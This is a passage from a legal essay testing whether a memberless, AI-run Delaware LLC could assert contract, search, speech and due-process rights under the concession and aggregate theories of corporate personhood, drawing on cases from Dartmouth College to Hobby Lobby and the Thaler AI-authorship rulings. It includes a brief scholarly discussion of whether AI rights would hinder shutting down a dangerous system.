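Banteka concludes that this case law does not support personhood for AI systems and should make legislators hesitate before granting it. Part of the argument is that some judges treat an artificial person as a group of individuals, which an AI system is not. The evidence on this point is thin. This reasoning was most common in the lower state courts, where it appeared in 3 of 12 cases. Two of those cases sought legal personhood for chimpanzees. In the third, according to Banteka's summary, the judges reasoned that an artificial person's personality is separate from its members', which if anything counts against treating it as a group of individuals.

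The figures also measure how often judges mentioned a ground, which may differ from how much it mattered to them. Banteka acknowledges that the ground about lawsuits is circular, because judges use the ability to sue as evidence of personhood, but an entity can normally sue only once the law treats it as a person.

The finding about statutes is the most useful one here. No American statute makes an AI system a person, but Delaware's LLC Act makes the test company a separate legal entity that can sue. The company therefore has both of the grounds that judges rely on most, even if an AI system makes its decisions.

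### Claims on behalf of the AI system itself

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years trying to get the law to recognise an AI system as a creator. In 2019 he applied to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by his system, the Creativity Machine. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that the form named the machine as the only author and Thaler as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

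Thaler also relied on the work-for-hire rule, under which an employer counts as the author of what its employees create. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the court answered that the rule requires a valid copyright, and that none can arise when the supposed author is a machine. Thaler could not claim to be the author himself, because he had told the Copyright Office that the machine was.

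On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's case. The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, had urged it to refuse, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). *The Final Word?* (Schneider, 2026) calls this the end of the road for Thaler, at least for now. The refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, but it leaves that court's ruling in place. Because the ruling approves the practice of the only office that registers American copyrights, it in effect applies across the country.

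Thaler had already lost a similar patent case, in which he named another of his systems, DABUS, as the inventor. In 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that an inventor must be a human being because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

Both cases resemble *FCC v. AT&T*, since in each the judges asked whether a role in a statute was open to something other than a human being. Neither was quite a claim by an AI system, because Thaler brought them and would have owned the copyright. We can also learn little from them about what a company can own. The test company could buy the copyright in a photographer's pictures of its lamps. It would get no copyright in an advertisement that its AI system wrote without any human contribution, so a rival could copy its advertisement against the delivery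 tax. Whether the state may ban the advertisement is a separate question.

### Applying both tests to the four claims

An artificial person can hold all four of the rights that the test company claims, although the right concerning the search is more limited. A court may still refuse these rights to an artificial person that has no members.

The lamp claim is the easiest because it needs only the legal capacity that Delaware gives LLCs by statute. It involves no constitutional right, so the judge has no reason to ask whether such a right is purely personal.

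The Fourth Amendment's protection against searches belongs to "the people", which is unhelpful wording for the shop, but in *Hale* the Court extended it to companies. The shop can therefore object to a demand for its logs without a warrant, though the Court has held that companies do not have the same privacy as individuals. It cannot refuse on the ground that the logs would incriminate it. If a grand jury issues a proper subpoena for the same logs, under *Hale* and *Braswell* the shop has only narrower objections, such as that the demand is far too broad. The customers whose details are in the logs may have interests of their own, just as the FCC protected individuals named in AT&T's file but not AT&T itself.

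The claim about political advertising does well on both tests. The free speech clause restricts what the government may do and does not mention who is speaking, and *Bellotti* shows that speech on public questions is not purely personal. The shop could even have met the Massachusetts rule that the Court struck down, because a tax on home deliveries would directly affect it. But the justices in *Bellotti* left open whether a reason too weak to justify restricting individuals' speech might justify restricting companies' speech. In 2012 the Court affirmed a ruling that upheld a ban on election spending by foreign nationals living in the United States, so the identity of the speaker sometimes matters. A state could argue that it also matters for AI-run companies.

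The shop would claim a hearing under the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects "any person" and has covered companies since the nineteenth century. It should base the claim on the property it could lose, such as its stock and bank balance, rather than on a liberty to exist, because the Court said in 1925 that corporations cannot claim the liberty the amendment guarantees. A property claim would also help if the shop has already dissolved for lack of a member. It would still own its property while winding up, so officials who wanted to take the bank balance would probably owe it a hearing, even if they owed it none about closing.

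## Testing the claim under the concession theory

Under the concession theory, a judge decides the test company's claims by asking what the state granted. The members' identity is irrelevant, so the founder's departure matters only if a statute makes it relevant. The theory is therefore easy to apply to a memberless company, at least for ordinary business. It is harder to apply when the company claims a right against the state, because the state could have withheld whatever it granted.

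### A fiction and a grant

The concession theory combines the idea that a company is a fiction, which lawyers treat as a person although no such person exists, with the idea that a company's legal existence comes from the state.

Innocent IV treated a community as a fictional person (*persona ficta*) without treating it as a king's creation. He argued that the Church could not excommunicate a community as a body because a fictional person had no soul.

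The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny combined the two ideas in an 1840 treatise on Roman law. He thought that only human beings are naturally capable of holding rights, and that the law extends this capacity to other things by a fiction, mainly so that they can own property. In his view the state had to approve each extension, because an invented person, unlike a human being, has no body by which others can recognize it as a holder of rights.

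This reasoning suits the test company rather well. A customer on a lamp shop's website cannot tell whether a person, a registered company or an abandoned program is behind it, and a public register can help. But while Savigny's point is a reason to make companies register, it doesn't follow that the state may choose which rights a registered company has.

American judges got the concession theory from England. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote his famous description of a corporation two decades before Savigny's treatise, and Pollman traces that description to two English lawyers. Edward Coke had called corporations invisible and immortal in 1612, and William Blackstone had called them artificial persons.

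Pollman notes that writers often merge two ideas that Dewey distinguished: that a company is a fiction, and that its legal status is a grant from the state. Someone could believe that a company is a fiction that private people create by agreement, or that it is a real organisation that still needs the state's permission to own a building. Only the idea of a grant gives the state control over the company's rights. Whether companies are fictions matters little here, because a company run by AI is no more fictional than one run by people.

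### Three early cases

A royal charter of 1769 let the trustees of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire choose their own successors. The state legislature enlarged the board to 21 and let the state's executive appoint the additional trustees. It also created a board of 25 overseers, 21 of them state appointees, with power over the trustees' most important acts. The trustees objected, and in 1819 the Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids a state to impair.

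In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, Marshall called a corporation "the mere creature of law", with only the properties that its charter gives it "either expressly or as incidental to its very existence". According to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021), earlier scholars treated this sentence and the one before it as almost talismanic. But the state lost the case, and Marshall found neither authority nor good reason for letting a government change the purposes for which an institution used its property just because the government had given the institution its legal powers.

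Marshall also faced a problem close to that of the memberless company, and considered it the most doubtful point in the case. The donors had parted with their money, the students came and went, and the trustees had nothing personal to gain, so it was unclear who had a right that the state could violate. Marshall answered that the trustees stood in the donors' place and could defend the donors' arrangements.

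The test company could argue that its AI system defends the founder's arrangements in the same way. But the Dartmouth trustees were people whom the charter had appointed to represent the donors, who had given their money to a charity. The lamp shop's founder made no such gift and left no person to represent her.

Pollman reports that states responded to the decision by reserving the power to amend or repeal the charters they granted. Delaware's LLC Act contains such a reservation. A state's power to change the terms therefore depends on what it reserved at the start, and creating the company is not enough.

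Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Bank of Augusta v. Earle*, which concerned a bank that Georgia had chartered. The bank's agent in Mobile, Alabama, had bought a $6,000 bill of exchange, a written order to pay a sum on a later date. Joseph Earle had endorsed the bill, so he became liable when the firm that was supposed to pay it did not. He argued that a Georgia bank could not make a valid contract in Alabama.

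The bank lost its constitutional argument. Chief Justice Taney wrote that a company can claim only the rights it has as a company, and that members who wanted to rely on their privileges as citizens would also have to accept personal liability for its debts. The bank still won the case because states normally recognise one another's companies as a courtesy, called comity, and Alabama had no clear policy against doing so.

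Taney's reasoning helps the test company in its dispute over the lamps. He held that a company's contract belongs to the legal entity and is "not the contract of the individual members", so the supplier gains nothing by pointing out that the company has no members. But his reasoning also relies on courtesy between states, which is a risk for the company because a state that clearly opposed AI-run companies could refuse to enforce their contracts there. The state bans on AI personhood are probably not clear enough to justify a refusal.

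In *Bank of Augusta* the company lost one of its arguments because of the theory, whereas in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) the theory decided the outcome. Virginia would not license an insurance company from another state until the company deposited bonds worth between $30,000 and $50,000. Samuel Paul, who represented several New York insurers, offered to meet every requirement except the deposit. Officials refused him a licence, he issued a policy anyway, and a Virginia court fined him $50. His lawyers told the Supreme Court that the Constitution protected trade between states whatever legal form the traders took, just as it did whether goods travelled by sail or by steam.

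The Court upheld the conviction, partly because it thought insurance was not commerce, a view it abandoned in 1944. It also held that companies are not citizens and have "only the attributes which the legislature has prescribed". They had no right to enter Virginia, so the state could admit them on whatever terms it liked. On this reasoning, a state could require the test company to post a bond or name a human representative. More worryingly for the shop, it could also require the company to stay silent about delivery taxes.

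### Political spending

In the twentieth century, the theory appeared mostly in arguments over political speech, usually on the losing side. Justice Powell's majority opinion in *Bellotti* called the view that companies have only the rights the state grants them "an extreme position" that contradicted the Court's earlier decisions.

Rehnquist's dissent in *Bellotti* contains the most useful modern version of the concession theory. He took up Marshall's phrase about properties incidental to a company's existence and asked which rights a company needs to do what the state created it to do. A state that lets a company own property implicitly promises not to take that property without due process, and a state that charters a newspaper company must expect it to need freedom of the press. Rehnquist did not think a commercial company needed political expression in the same way. The state gives it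 limited liability and a potentially endless life to make it economically efficient, and he thought a legislature could reasonably find those advantages dangerous in politics.

Justice White's dissent in the same case also described companies as something the state creates to further public welfare. But White relied more on the need to protect shareholders from funding opinions they reject, and on the danger of company spending. Before one Montana referendum in 1976, companies contributed about $144,000 to the winning side, while their opponents raised $451. The test company has no shareholders to protect, so a state would have to rely on the danger of company spending.

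A majority of the Supreme Court relied on the theory in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990). Michigan barred companies from spending their general funds on advertisements for or against candidates for state office, although they could use a separate political fund. The Chamber, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to buy a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate. The Court accepted that the Chamber had free speech rights but upheld the ban. It reasoned that state law helps companies build up wealth that has little to do with public support for their political ideas, and that the state could guard against the effects of that wealth on elections.

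The *Austin* argument treats state-conferred advantages as a reason to limit a company's rights, which is a more modest claim than that companies have no rights except by grant. Limited liability gives the test company's shop little advantage, because it protects members and the shop has none. Endless life matters more, since the shop could save for decades without an owner asking for a share of the profits. The shop's ability to write a thousand advertisements overnight doesn't come from the state, and Joan's bakery could use the same software.

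In *Citizens United* (2010) the Court struck down a federal limit on companies' election spending and overruled *Austin*. Justice Stevens, dissenting, quoted Marshall's description of a corporation as an artificial being to support his claim that the framers took it for granted that legislatures could regulate companies comprehensively. Justice Scalia replied that corporations were familiar when the First Amendment was written and that its text excludes no category of speaker.

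Pollman finds this history murky. Scalia's examples of early corporate political speech came from one religious corporation and two political ones, not from businesses. But modern business corporations were rare then. Of the 317 companies that states chartered between 1780 and 1801, fewer than 4 percent were for general business. The framers had little reason to consider whether a business had a right to campaign against a tax, let alone whether a business with no people in it did.

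Powell himself returned to the theory in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), where he quoted Marshall's description with approval in upholding a state law on corporate takeovers. Pollman presents this as an inconsistency, and as a matter of theory it is one. But the takeover law dealt with how companies run themselves, which state law has always governed, while the Massachusetts law in *Bellotti* dealt with what companies told the public. If that difference matters, a state has a stronger case for requiring every LLC to have a human manager than for forbidding the LLC to advertise.

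### Three objections

Pollman's main objection is that the theory assumes much more state control than there now is. In the early nineteenth century a legislature usually voted on each charter separately, typically for a public project such as a bridge or a ferry. It might cap the company's capital and lifespan, and courts could hold the company to its stated purpose. Critics attacked these special charters as a source of monopoly and corruption. By the 1850s many states had general laws that let people form companies without a legislative vote, and by the end of the century this was normal. A founder now files a form, and can move the company to another state if she dislikes the rules.

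One reply is that a benefit open to everybody is still a benefit. Pollman accepts that limited liability and legal personality may still be concessions, and cites scholars who think people could not practically get them by contract. Joan and Peter would need every possible creditor, including the cyclist Ahmed hits, to agree in advance not to pursue their houses. *(Mis)Conceptions of the Corporation* (Dibadj 2013) also relies on the state's continuing role in chartering companies, and argues that a corporation should have only the rights its creator gives it.

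The reply is stronger when the company has no members. Without the LLC statute, Joan and Peter could still run a bakery as partners and own the ovens together, but the test company's AI system could not own anything, because no law makes it a person. Chesterman thinks there is little doubt that a state could give legal personality to something new, including an AI system, though he advises against it for now. He also notes that recognition as a person remains in practice "in the gift of the state", whatever theorists say a company deserves.

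A second objection is that the theory cannot explain why companies hold several constitutional rights against the state that registered them. Dibadj accepts the mismatch and thinks the decisions recognising those rights are wrong. A scholar can take that position, but a trial judge has to follow *Citizens United*. Rehnquist's version explains more of these rights, because a grant can include unstated rights, but it still doesn't explain the speech rights that the Court now recognises.

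The theory also gives little guidance on governments that granted nothing. Delaware created the test company, so if federal agents want its server logs or Ohio bans its advertisements, neither government can say that it created the company. In 1869 Ohio could have replied that it didn't have to let the company in. That answer is much weaker now, because the Court has since limited what states may demand of out-of-state companies.

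The third objection is that a state may not make just any demand as a condition of a benefit, even one it was free to refuse. Lawyers call this the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. In *Terral v. Burke Construction Co.* (1922), the Court stopped Arkansas from revoking an out-of-state company's licence for using the federal courts. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), it held that a teacher at a state college could sue over losing his job for criticising the college's governing board, even if he had no right to the job. Scalia applied the same principle to companies in his dissent in *Austin*, and the majority in *Citizens United* adopted his point.

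Defenders of the theory can answer that defining a benefit differs from punishing someone who receives it. Delaware does not let LLCs carry on banking, and few people would call that a penalty. A legislature could likewise create a special company for AI-run retail with only the power to trade.

Concession theorists have a further answer that applies only to memberless companies. The doctrine protects people from having to give up a right they already had. The teacher could criticise the board before he took the job, and Joan could campaign against a tax before she opened the bakery. The test company had no right to speak before Delaware registered it, so the state has not made it give one up. I think this is the concession theory's best argument against the shop, but it is incomplete. The founder was free to speak, and a ban may stop her from leaving money to argue for her views. The people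 who would have read the advertisements also lose something, which is a separate reason to protect the speech.

### The lamps, the logs and the advertisement

If the statute allows the company to exist, the lamp contract is an easy case under the concession theory, because the state has granted the company the capacity to sue. The only serious question is whether Delaware has granted anything to a company that is meant to operate permanently without members. A legislature could settle this with one sentence of legislation, and the theory would give no reason to object.

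The theory points toward a weak right, or none, for the server logs. In *Hale v. Henkel*, Justice Harlan quoted Marshall's description to argue that companies should have no protection from unreasonable searches. The majority did not go that far, but it also relied on the privileges that the state grants. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which Pollman quotes, the Court wrote that government favours "often carry with them an enhanced measure of regulation".

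These are good reasons to let Delaware require AI-run companies to keep logs and produce them for inspectors, but weaker reasons to let police demand everything without a warrant when no statute had warned the founder. The judge must follow *Hale* in any case, so the shop keeps the weaker protection that companies have unless its lack of members makes a difference, which it does not under the concession theory.

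A strict version of the theory would have the greatest effect on the political advertisement. If companies have only the rights the state grants, the ban is valid. But even the dissenters in *Bellotti* might not have gone that far. Rehnquist objected to a constitutional right to campaign on matters with no material effect on the company's business, and White would have exempted activity closely connected with the business. A ban on all political advertising by AI-run companies would cover even advertisements about a tax on the shop's own deliveries, so it is broader than the law they voted to uphold.

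### Dissolution and the hearing

The power to grant a company's existence might seem to include the power to end it by letter. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) rely on something like this in the debate about whether rights for AI would be dangerous. Several prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, have opposed such rights because the rights might prevent humans from shutting down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon mostly discuss future AI systems that a state might recognise as natural persons. They argue that the law could still allow a reversible shutdown of such a system, as it allows quarantine for humans.

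They think AI-run companies are a simpler case because the state creates companies and can already dissolve them without raising a conflict between fundamental rights. They add that the state has "some" discretion and must act according to law, but do not set out the procedure.

The conclusion is right as far as it goes, since nobody thinks a company has a right to exist forever. But the argument is too quick to conclude that a state can destroy a company because it created it. New Hampshire's role in Dartmouth College's legal existence did not let it take the college over. A state today can end a company because its statutes specify when and how.

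Dissolution ends the company, but the AI system that controlled it keeps running until somebody turns it off, and might even manage the winding up. Officials worried about what the system might do would need an order against whoever hosts it, or a court-appointed person to take over the winding up.

The procedure depends on the reason for closing the shop. Delaware cancels an LLC that has not paid its annual tax for three years. If the state alleges that the company has misused its powers, the attorney general has to go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which can appoint someone to wind the company up. Under the uniform act, a company that misses a report or a fee gets notice and 60 days to fix the problem. So if the officials' letter alleges misconduct, the shop can object that they used the wrong procedure, without relying on the Constitution.

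If a statute did allow closure by letter, the shop would have to rely on due process, which the concession theory supports more than one might expect. On Rehnquist's account, a state that lets a company own property has implicitly promised not to take that property arbitrarily. Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. This test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and Alexander and Simon apply it to their imagined AI persons.

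The private interest here is the shop's property, on which its creditors and customers depend. Officials could wrongly conclude that the shop has no member even though a second company joined before the founder left. Checking would take one document and a short hearing. If the shop were doing serious harm, officials could probably act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as courts have long allowed when inspectors seize spoiled food. Otherwise they should hold the hearing before closing the shop.

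## Testing the claim under the aggregate theory

Under the aggregate theory, a company has only the rights that its members bring to it, so a judge looks at who those members are. The test company probably has no members, which seems to defeat its claims against the state. The argument therefore depends on who else might count as a member, and on how little a human member can do and still count.

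### How a right passes from a member to a company

Suppose again that police want to search the bakery's files. Joan has a right against unreasonable searches, and she does not lose it by keeping her papers at the bakery instead of at home. But the papers belong to the bakery, so the bakery has to object in court. It has no additional right of its own and only lets Joan and Peter defend the rights they already had under a single name.

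Without some rule like this, a state could restrict people through their organisation when it could not restrict them directly. Winkler describes two cases that the Supreme Court decided in opposite ways. In 1908 it ruled against Berea College, which had challenged a Kentucky law against teaching Black and white students together. The justices reasoned that a state may withhold from a corporation powers that it could not deny to an individual, and that the college could not borrow the rights of citizens. Fifty years later the Court let the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that was also a corporation, rely on its members' freedom of association. Alabama had sued the NAACP for failing to register as an out-of-state company, and a judge had ordered it to hand over its membership list. The Court reasoned that people joined the NAACP to express their own views more effectively, and found the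 organisation and its members "in every practical sense identical".

Many economists use a wider version, in which a firm is a web of contracts among the people who supply it with money, labour and goods, with the company as the common party to every contract. In *The Personhood Paradox*, a 2019 response to Winkler's book on corporate rights, Padfield notes that lawyers often pair this view with the aggregate theory. Padfield quotes the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, who argues that regulating a company affects everyone in the web, and that the company can usefully represent them all when they seek constitutional protection. The bakery would then represent its landlord and staff as well as Joan and Peter.

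Critics answer that people cannot create a corporation by contract alone, because they must apply to the state. Viewing a corporation as a web of contracts is still attractive for the test company, because the web includes people even after the founder leaves.

### Whose rights the courts were protecting

In 1805 Georgia taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States, a company that Congress had chartered. The bank refused to pay, and two years later a man acting for Peter Deveaux, the tax collector, carried off two boxes that each held $1,000 in silver. The bank sued both men in federal court, which could hear the case only if it was between citizens of different states. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Justice Johnson ruled against the bank in the lower court because its officials were "so totally sunk in their corporate state of existence" that their own citizenship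 was irrelevant.

Marshall reversed that ruling in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809). He agreed that a company is "certainly not a citizen". It could sue only because its members were citizens and could use their right to sue under the company's name.

Members' citizenship could also keep a company out of federal court. In *Hope Insurance Company of Providence v. Boardman*, decided at about the same time, the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was not enough for the court papers to describe the insurer as a Rhode Island company without stating its members' citizenship. Justice Story later ruled, as a circuit judge, that every member had to be a citizen of a state other than the defendant's.

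In *Deveaux*, the bank's own lawyer, Binney, argued that a corporation must exist by means of natural persons and would be extinct if all its members died. This is the point in the case most awkward for the test company. The Court did not rule on it, and modern statutes give an LLC at least some time to find a new member. But when Binney argued for looking through the company, he assumed that a judge would find people behind it.

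Justice Stephen Field later explained how an injury to a company's property also harms its members. California's 1879 constitution let most landowners deduct a mortgage from their land's taxable value but denied railroads this deduction. If a farmer and a railroad owned adjoining tracts, each worth $100,000 with an $80,000 mortgage, the farmer would owe $400 and the railroad $2,000 at a tax rate of 2 percent.

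Field, sitting in a lower federal court, decided for the railroad in the *Railroad Tax Cases* (1882). He thought it would be "a most singular result" if people lost constitutional protection by joining a corporation. Members can expect dividends while the company lasts and a share of what remains when it closes, so a state that takes the company's property also takes something from them. The same reasoning led him to conclude that a company could not claim the constitutional protection of life and liberty, because its members' lives and liberties are not the company's.

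*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* (1886) was a U.S. Supreme Court case about railroad taxes. Before oral argument, Chief Justice Waite announced that the Court did not want to hear whether the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause applied to the railroad corporations in the case. "We are all of opinion that it does," he said. The written decision instead depended on whether the right officials had valued the railroad's fences. Neither Waite's remark nor the headnote that later judges mistook for a ruling gives a reason for applying the clause to corporations.

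The lack of a reason matters more for an AI-run company than it did for a railroad. The test company qualifies if the amendment covers companies simply because the word "person" includes artificial persons. Under Field's reasoning, a company qualifies only if it has members, or at least people with a similar stake.

In *Citizens United*, Justice Kennedy came closer to giving a reason. Winkler points out that Kennedy never calls companies people in the majority opinion. Kennedy described a corporation as "an association that has taken on the corporate form" and wrote that Congress may not punish "citizens, or associations of citizens" for political speech. He also relied on the public's interest in hearing speech from any source, but that is a separate argument that doesn't depend on the corporation having members.

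The fullest modern statement of the theory comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc.* (2014). The Green family owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, and the Hahn family owned another company in the case. Federal rules required the companies' employee health plans to cover four methods of contraception that the families believed could destroy an embryo. If Hobby Lobby kept its health plan but excluded these methods, it could owe about $475 million a year.

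The Court applied a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, and did not decide whether companies have religious freedom under the Constitution. The Act protects the religious exercise of a "person", a term that includes companies here, as in most federal statutes.

Justice Alito's majority opinion went further than the statute. He wrote that whenever the law extends rights to companies, "whether constitutional or statutory", it does so to protect the people associated with them, and he named a different group for each right. In his account, the ban on unreasonable searches protects the privacy of employees and others associated with the company, the rule against taking property without compensation protects everyone with a financial stake in it, and religious freedom protects the humans who own and control it. A judge who follows Alito therefore has to ask whose interest a particular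 right protects, and the answer will not always be the members.

The lower court in one of the cases had objected that companies do not pray or worship apart from the people in them. Alito agreed but thought this beside the point, because without the people who own, run and work for them companies "cannot do anything at all". There was little reason to doubt that in 2014, but the test company is a counterexample, since it buys lamps and answers customers with no owner, human manager or employee. Alito's reason for protecting companies was the people in them, so it does not apply to the test company, though its lawyer might argue that his reasoning is out of date.

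### The four claims without members

Applied strictly, the aggregate theory makes even the lamp contract hard to explain, because the contract would belong to the shop's members and the shop has none. In practice this doesn't matter, because the shop's capacity to sue comes from Delaware's statute.

The absence of members may still affect which court hears the case. In 1844 the Supreme Court began treating a corporation as a citizen of the state that chartered it, as Lewis (2022) notes in *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux*. For LLCs, however, federal courts still look at the members' citizenship. The shop has no members, so it should probably sue in state court to recover its money from an out-of-state supplier.

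The claims against the state are weaker. No member's papers are in the server logs, no association of citizens wants to campaign against the delivery tax, and no member would lose dividends if the officials closed the shop. On the aggregate theory, there is no one whose rights the shop could assert, so all three claims fail unless somebody can take the members' place.

### People who might take the members' place

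The founder is the obvious candidate, since she chose the software and wrote the operating agreement. The advertisement may be her delayed speech, much as a will carries out a dead person's wishes. This argument would have some force if the agreement said that the shop should oppose delivery taxes. But the AI system chose the subject after she had left, and she may support the tax. She can also still buy an advertisement in her own name.

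Her position is stronger if she kept her right to the profits. Field's argument depended on dividends and a share of the remaining assets, and he did not mention votes. A founder who gave up her membership but still receives the payouts loses money when the state seizes the bank balance, just as a shareholder would. So does anyone to whom she assigned the payouts, such as a niece. The shop could therefore reasonably ask for a hearing on behalf of anyone who receives the payouts. It could not run political advertisements on the niece's behalf, because a right to be paid does not make the advertisements an expression of her views.

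*Deveaux* poses a difficulty even for the hearing. A lawyer in the case compared a company to a trustee, who holds property for somebody else's benefit. Marshall rejected the comparison because a trustee is a real person who sues in his own right, whereas a company's name stands for its members. If he was right, a beneficiary who is not a member has no automatic claim to speak through the company. Alito's broader phrase, covering everyone with a financial stake, would include the niece.

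The aggregate theory would also count creditors among the people behind a corporation. Conkling, arguing for the Southern Pacific, included its "creditors and stockholders" among the persons whom the Fourteenth Amendment protected. The creditors had a large stake, since the railroad still owed almost $31 million on its mortgage, according to the text of the *Santa Clara* opinion in Reclaim Democracy!'s *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (2012).

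But a creditor's stake is limited to the debt. Suppose the test company has $200,000 in the bank and owes its suppliers $40,000. The suppliers have good reason to object if the state takes everything, but no reason to care about the other $160,000. They might welcome an orderly closure, which would get them paid sooner. A court could protect them by requiring that they be notified and paid first, without recognising that the shop has any right to continue.

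The customers are the shop's strongest basis for challenging the search, because the logs contain their names, addresses and purchases, and Alito wrote that protection from searches serves "others associated with the company." But the shop can assert only a right that the customers themselves have. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank's customers had no Fourth Amendment claim over the bank's records of their accounts. It has since protected some phone location records, but an ordinary list of lamp purchases probably falls under the older rule. If the shop had a human packer whose messages were on the same server, Alito's reasoning would apply more directly, because he named employees first.

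The web of contracts includes all these people, but they have less in common than it seems. They can share an interest in the shop's solvency, but they don't share a view about delivery taxes, and some may want a tax that favours shops on their own street. The web even includes the supplier who kept the money for the lamps. If the company has no members, nothing in the web identifies the people whose opinion the company is supposed to express.

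### How much a member has to do

Suppose the founder never withdrew. She still owns the whole shop, never looks at it, and learns about the advertisement from a neighbour.

Her ownership is enough to support the shop's claim to a hearing, because Field's argument depends on a member who would lose money, and she would. She has little privacy of her own at stake in the search if the logs record only what customers bought, although *Hale* still gives the shop some protection. The advertisement is a harder case than the hearing or the search.

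Shareholders of large companies already have little say in what those companies do. Millions of people own shares through pension funds and could not name most of the companies they partly own, let alone describe their political advertising. *Citizens United* did not require anyone to check whether shareholders agreed with what their company said. If these shareholders form an association of citizens, it is hard to see why the founder does not count. She has more power over the shop than they have over an oil company, because she could stop the campaign tomorrow.

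A state might reply that human directors and executives chose the oil company's advertisement, whereas software chose hers. That difference is real, but on the usual version of the theory the rights come from the members, and a company's directors may not share their politics. A state that relies on the directors has changed the theory to one in which rights come from the people who run a company instead of the people who own it.

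*Hobby Lobby* requires more of members, at least for religious claims. Alito relied on the fact that a single family owned and controlled each company and that nobody disputed the families' sincerity. The Court did not decide whether the statute protects publicly traded companies, but thought it unlikely that unrelated shareholders, including institutional investors, would agree to run a company on the same religious beliefs. It also said that a company's claim would fail if it had invented the belief to save money. An AI-run shop could therefore claim a religious exemption only if a human owner actually held the belief and had the shop act on it.

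The NAACP case provides a similar test for members in name only. People joined the NAACP to advance their own views, but the 1,000 members in Bayern's example joined an LLC for a small payment and could not change any of its decisions. If they receive some of its profits, they have property to protect, but it would be hard to justify calling the software's political advertising an expression of their association.

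When the member is another company, a judge can trace ownership upwards until they reach people. Federal courts already do this through every layer of ownership to determine an LLC's citizenship. If two companies own each other, the tracing never ends. Company A's rights would have to come from B, and B's from A, so on this theory neither has any.

Mixed ownership is harder. Suppose a human owns 1 percent of the shop and the rest belongs to two companies that own each other. A property claim could in principle cover only her share, but an advertisement cannot be divided by ownership share. Under Story's citizenship rule, one member with the wrong citizenship kept the whole company out of federal court. The Supreme Court has no such rule for speech, so her 1 percent stake might be enough to protect the entire advertising campaign.

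### Separate for debts, the same for rights

The main criticism of the theory is that courts ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners when they grant rights, but insist on it when somebody wants to be paid. Winkler's example is the Greens, the family that owns Hobby Lobby. A customer who slips in one of its shops can sue the company but not the family, and the family would surely insist on the difference. Yet when the dispute was about their faith, the Greens argued that they and the company were the same, and the Court agreed. Winkler compares this to veil piercing, which company law reserves for rare cases of fraud or abuse but constitutional law has made routine. Taney made much the same complaint earlier, in *Bank of Augusta*.

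Padfield disputes the description more than the pattern. Veil piercing makes shareholders pay and does not enlarge their rights, so using the term here may mislead a court. Padfield also points out that a company has to be a legal person before it can come to court. In *Hobby Lobby*, the Court needed the company to be a "person" under the statute before it could look to the owners to decide how far the protection went. That makes the reasoning more orderly, but the Greens still benefit both ways, and Padfield allows that the two descriptions may amount to the same thing.

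A better reply is that investors' limited liability is not an attribute of personhood, as Gindis and Singer (2021) note in *The Corporate Baby in the Bathwater*, a defence of corporate personhood. A legislature could recognise a company as a legal person and still make its members pay its debts. Legislatures decide who pays as a separate matter, largely to encourage investment, so Joan can consistently accept limited liability and object to a search of the bakery.

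This reply works well for searches and property, but less well for speech. If Joan writes an advertisement that libels the mill, she is liable for her own words, whatever the bakery owes. A passive owner can claim the advertisement as her own speech when the state tries to ban it, but avoid liability when it libels the mill because someone else wrote it. Shareholders in large companies can already do this, and AI managers would let the owners of many small companies do it too. The inconsistency disappears if the company has no members, because nobody is claiming the rights or escaping the debts.

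The theory also favours owners over other people in the company. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Hobby Lobby*, objected that the majority took no account of the decision's effect on thousands of women, both employees and employees' dependents, who did not share the owners' faith.

None of this seems to have concerned the Court much. In *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018), a Colorado baker who ran his shop as a corporation had refused to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple. Corporate law professors, including Padfield, told the justices not to attribute shareholders' constitutional interests to a company. The Court ruled for the baker without discussing the point.

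### Ordinary companies and AI-run ones

The aggregate theory supports denying constitutional rights to a company with no human members, and a judge can reach that result without questioning *Citizens United* or *Hobby Lobby*. For a judge bound by both decisions, this is a considerable advantage over the concession theory, which fits them badly.

The aggregate theory does not support denying rights to AI-run companies as a class. If Joan and Peter let software run the bakery, they still own it, they still lose money when the state takes its property, and they may agree with every word of its advertisements. A ban on political advertising by all AI-run companies would restrict them as well as the test company. Under this theory, a company's rights should depend on who owns it, and who makes the daily decisions should matter only where a right depends on somebody's actual beliefs.

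A lack of members cannot by itself rule out rights for a company. Many American charities and universities have a board and no members, yet they own property, publish political opinions and resist searches, and few people would want to take those rights away. Defenders of the theory can say that the rights come from trustees, donors, staff and students, much as Marshall looked to the trustees and donors in *Dartmouth College*. The test company has no comparable people behind it, but an AI-run charity with human donors might.

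The line is also easy to cross. Before she leaves, the founder could sell a cousin 1 percent of the shop for $50, and the shop would then have a human member. A judge could ask whether the cousin receives any profits, knows about the advertisement, or could stop it. Courts do not ask those questions about people who own a few shares in an oil company, and the aggregate theory does not explain why they should ask them only about the cousin.

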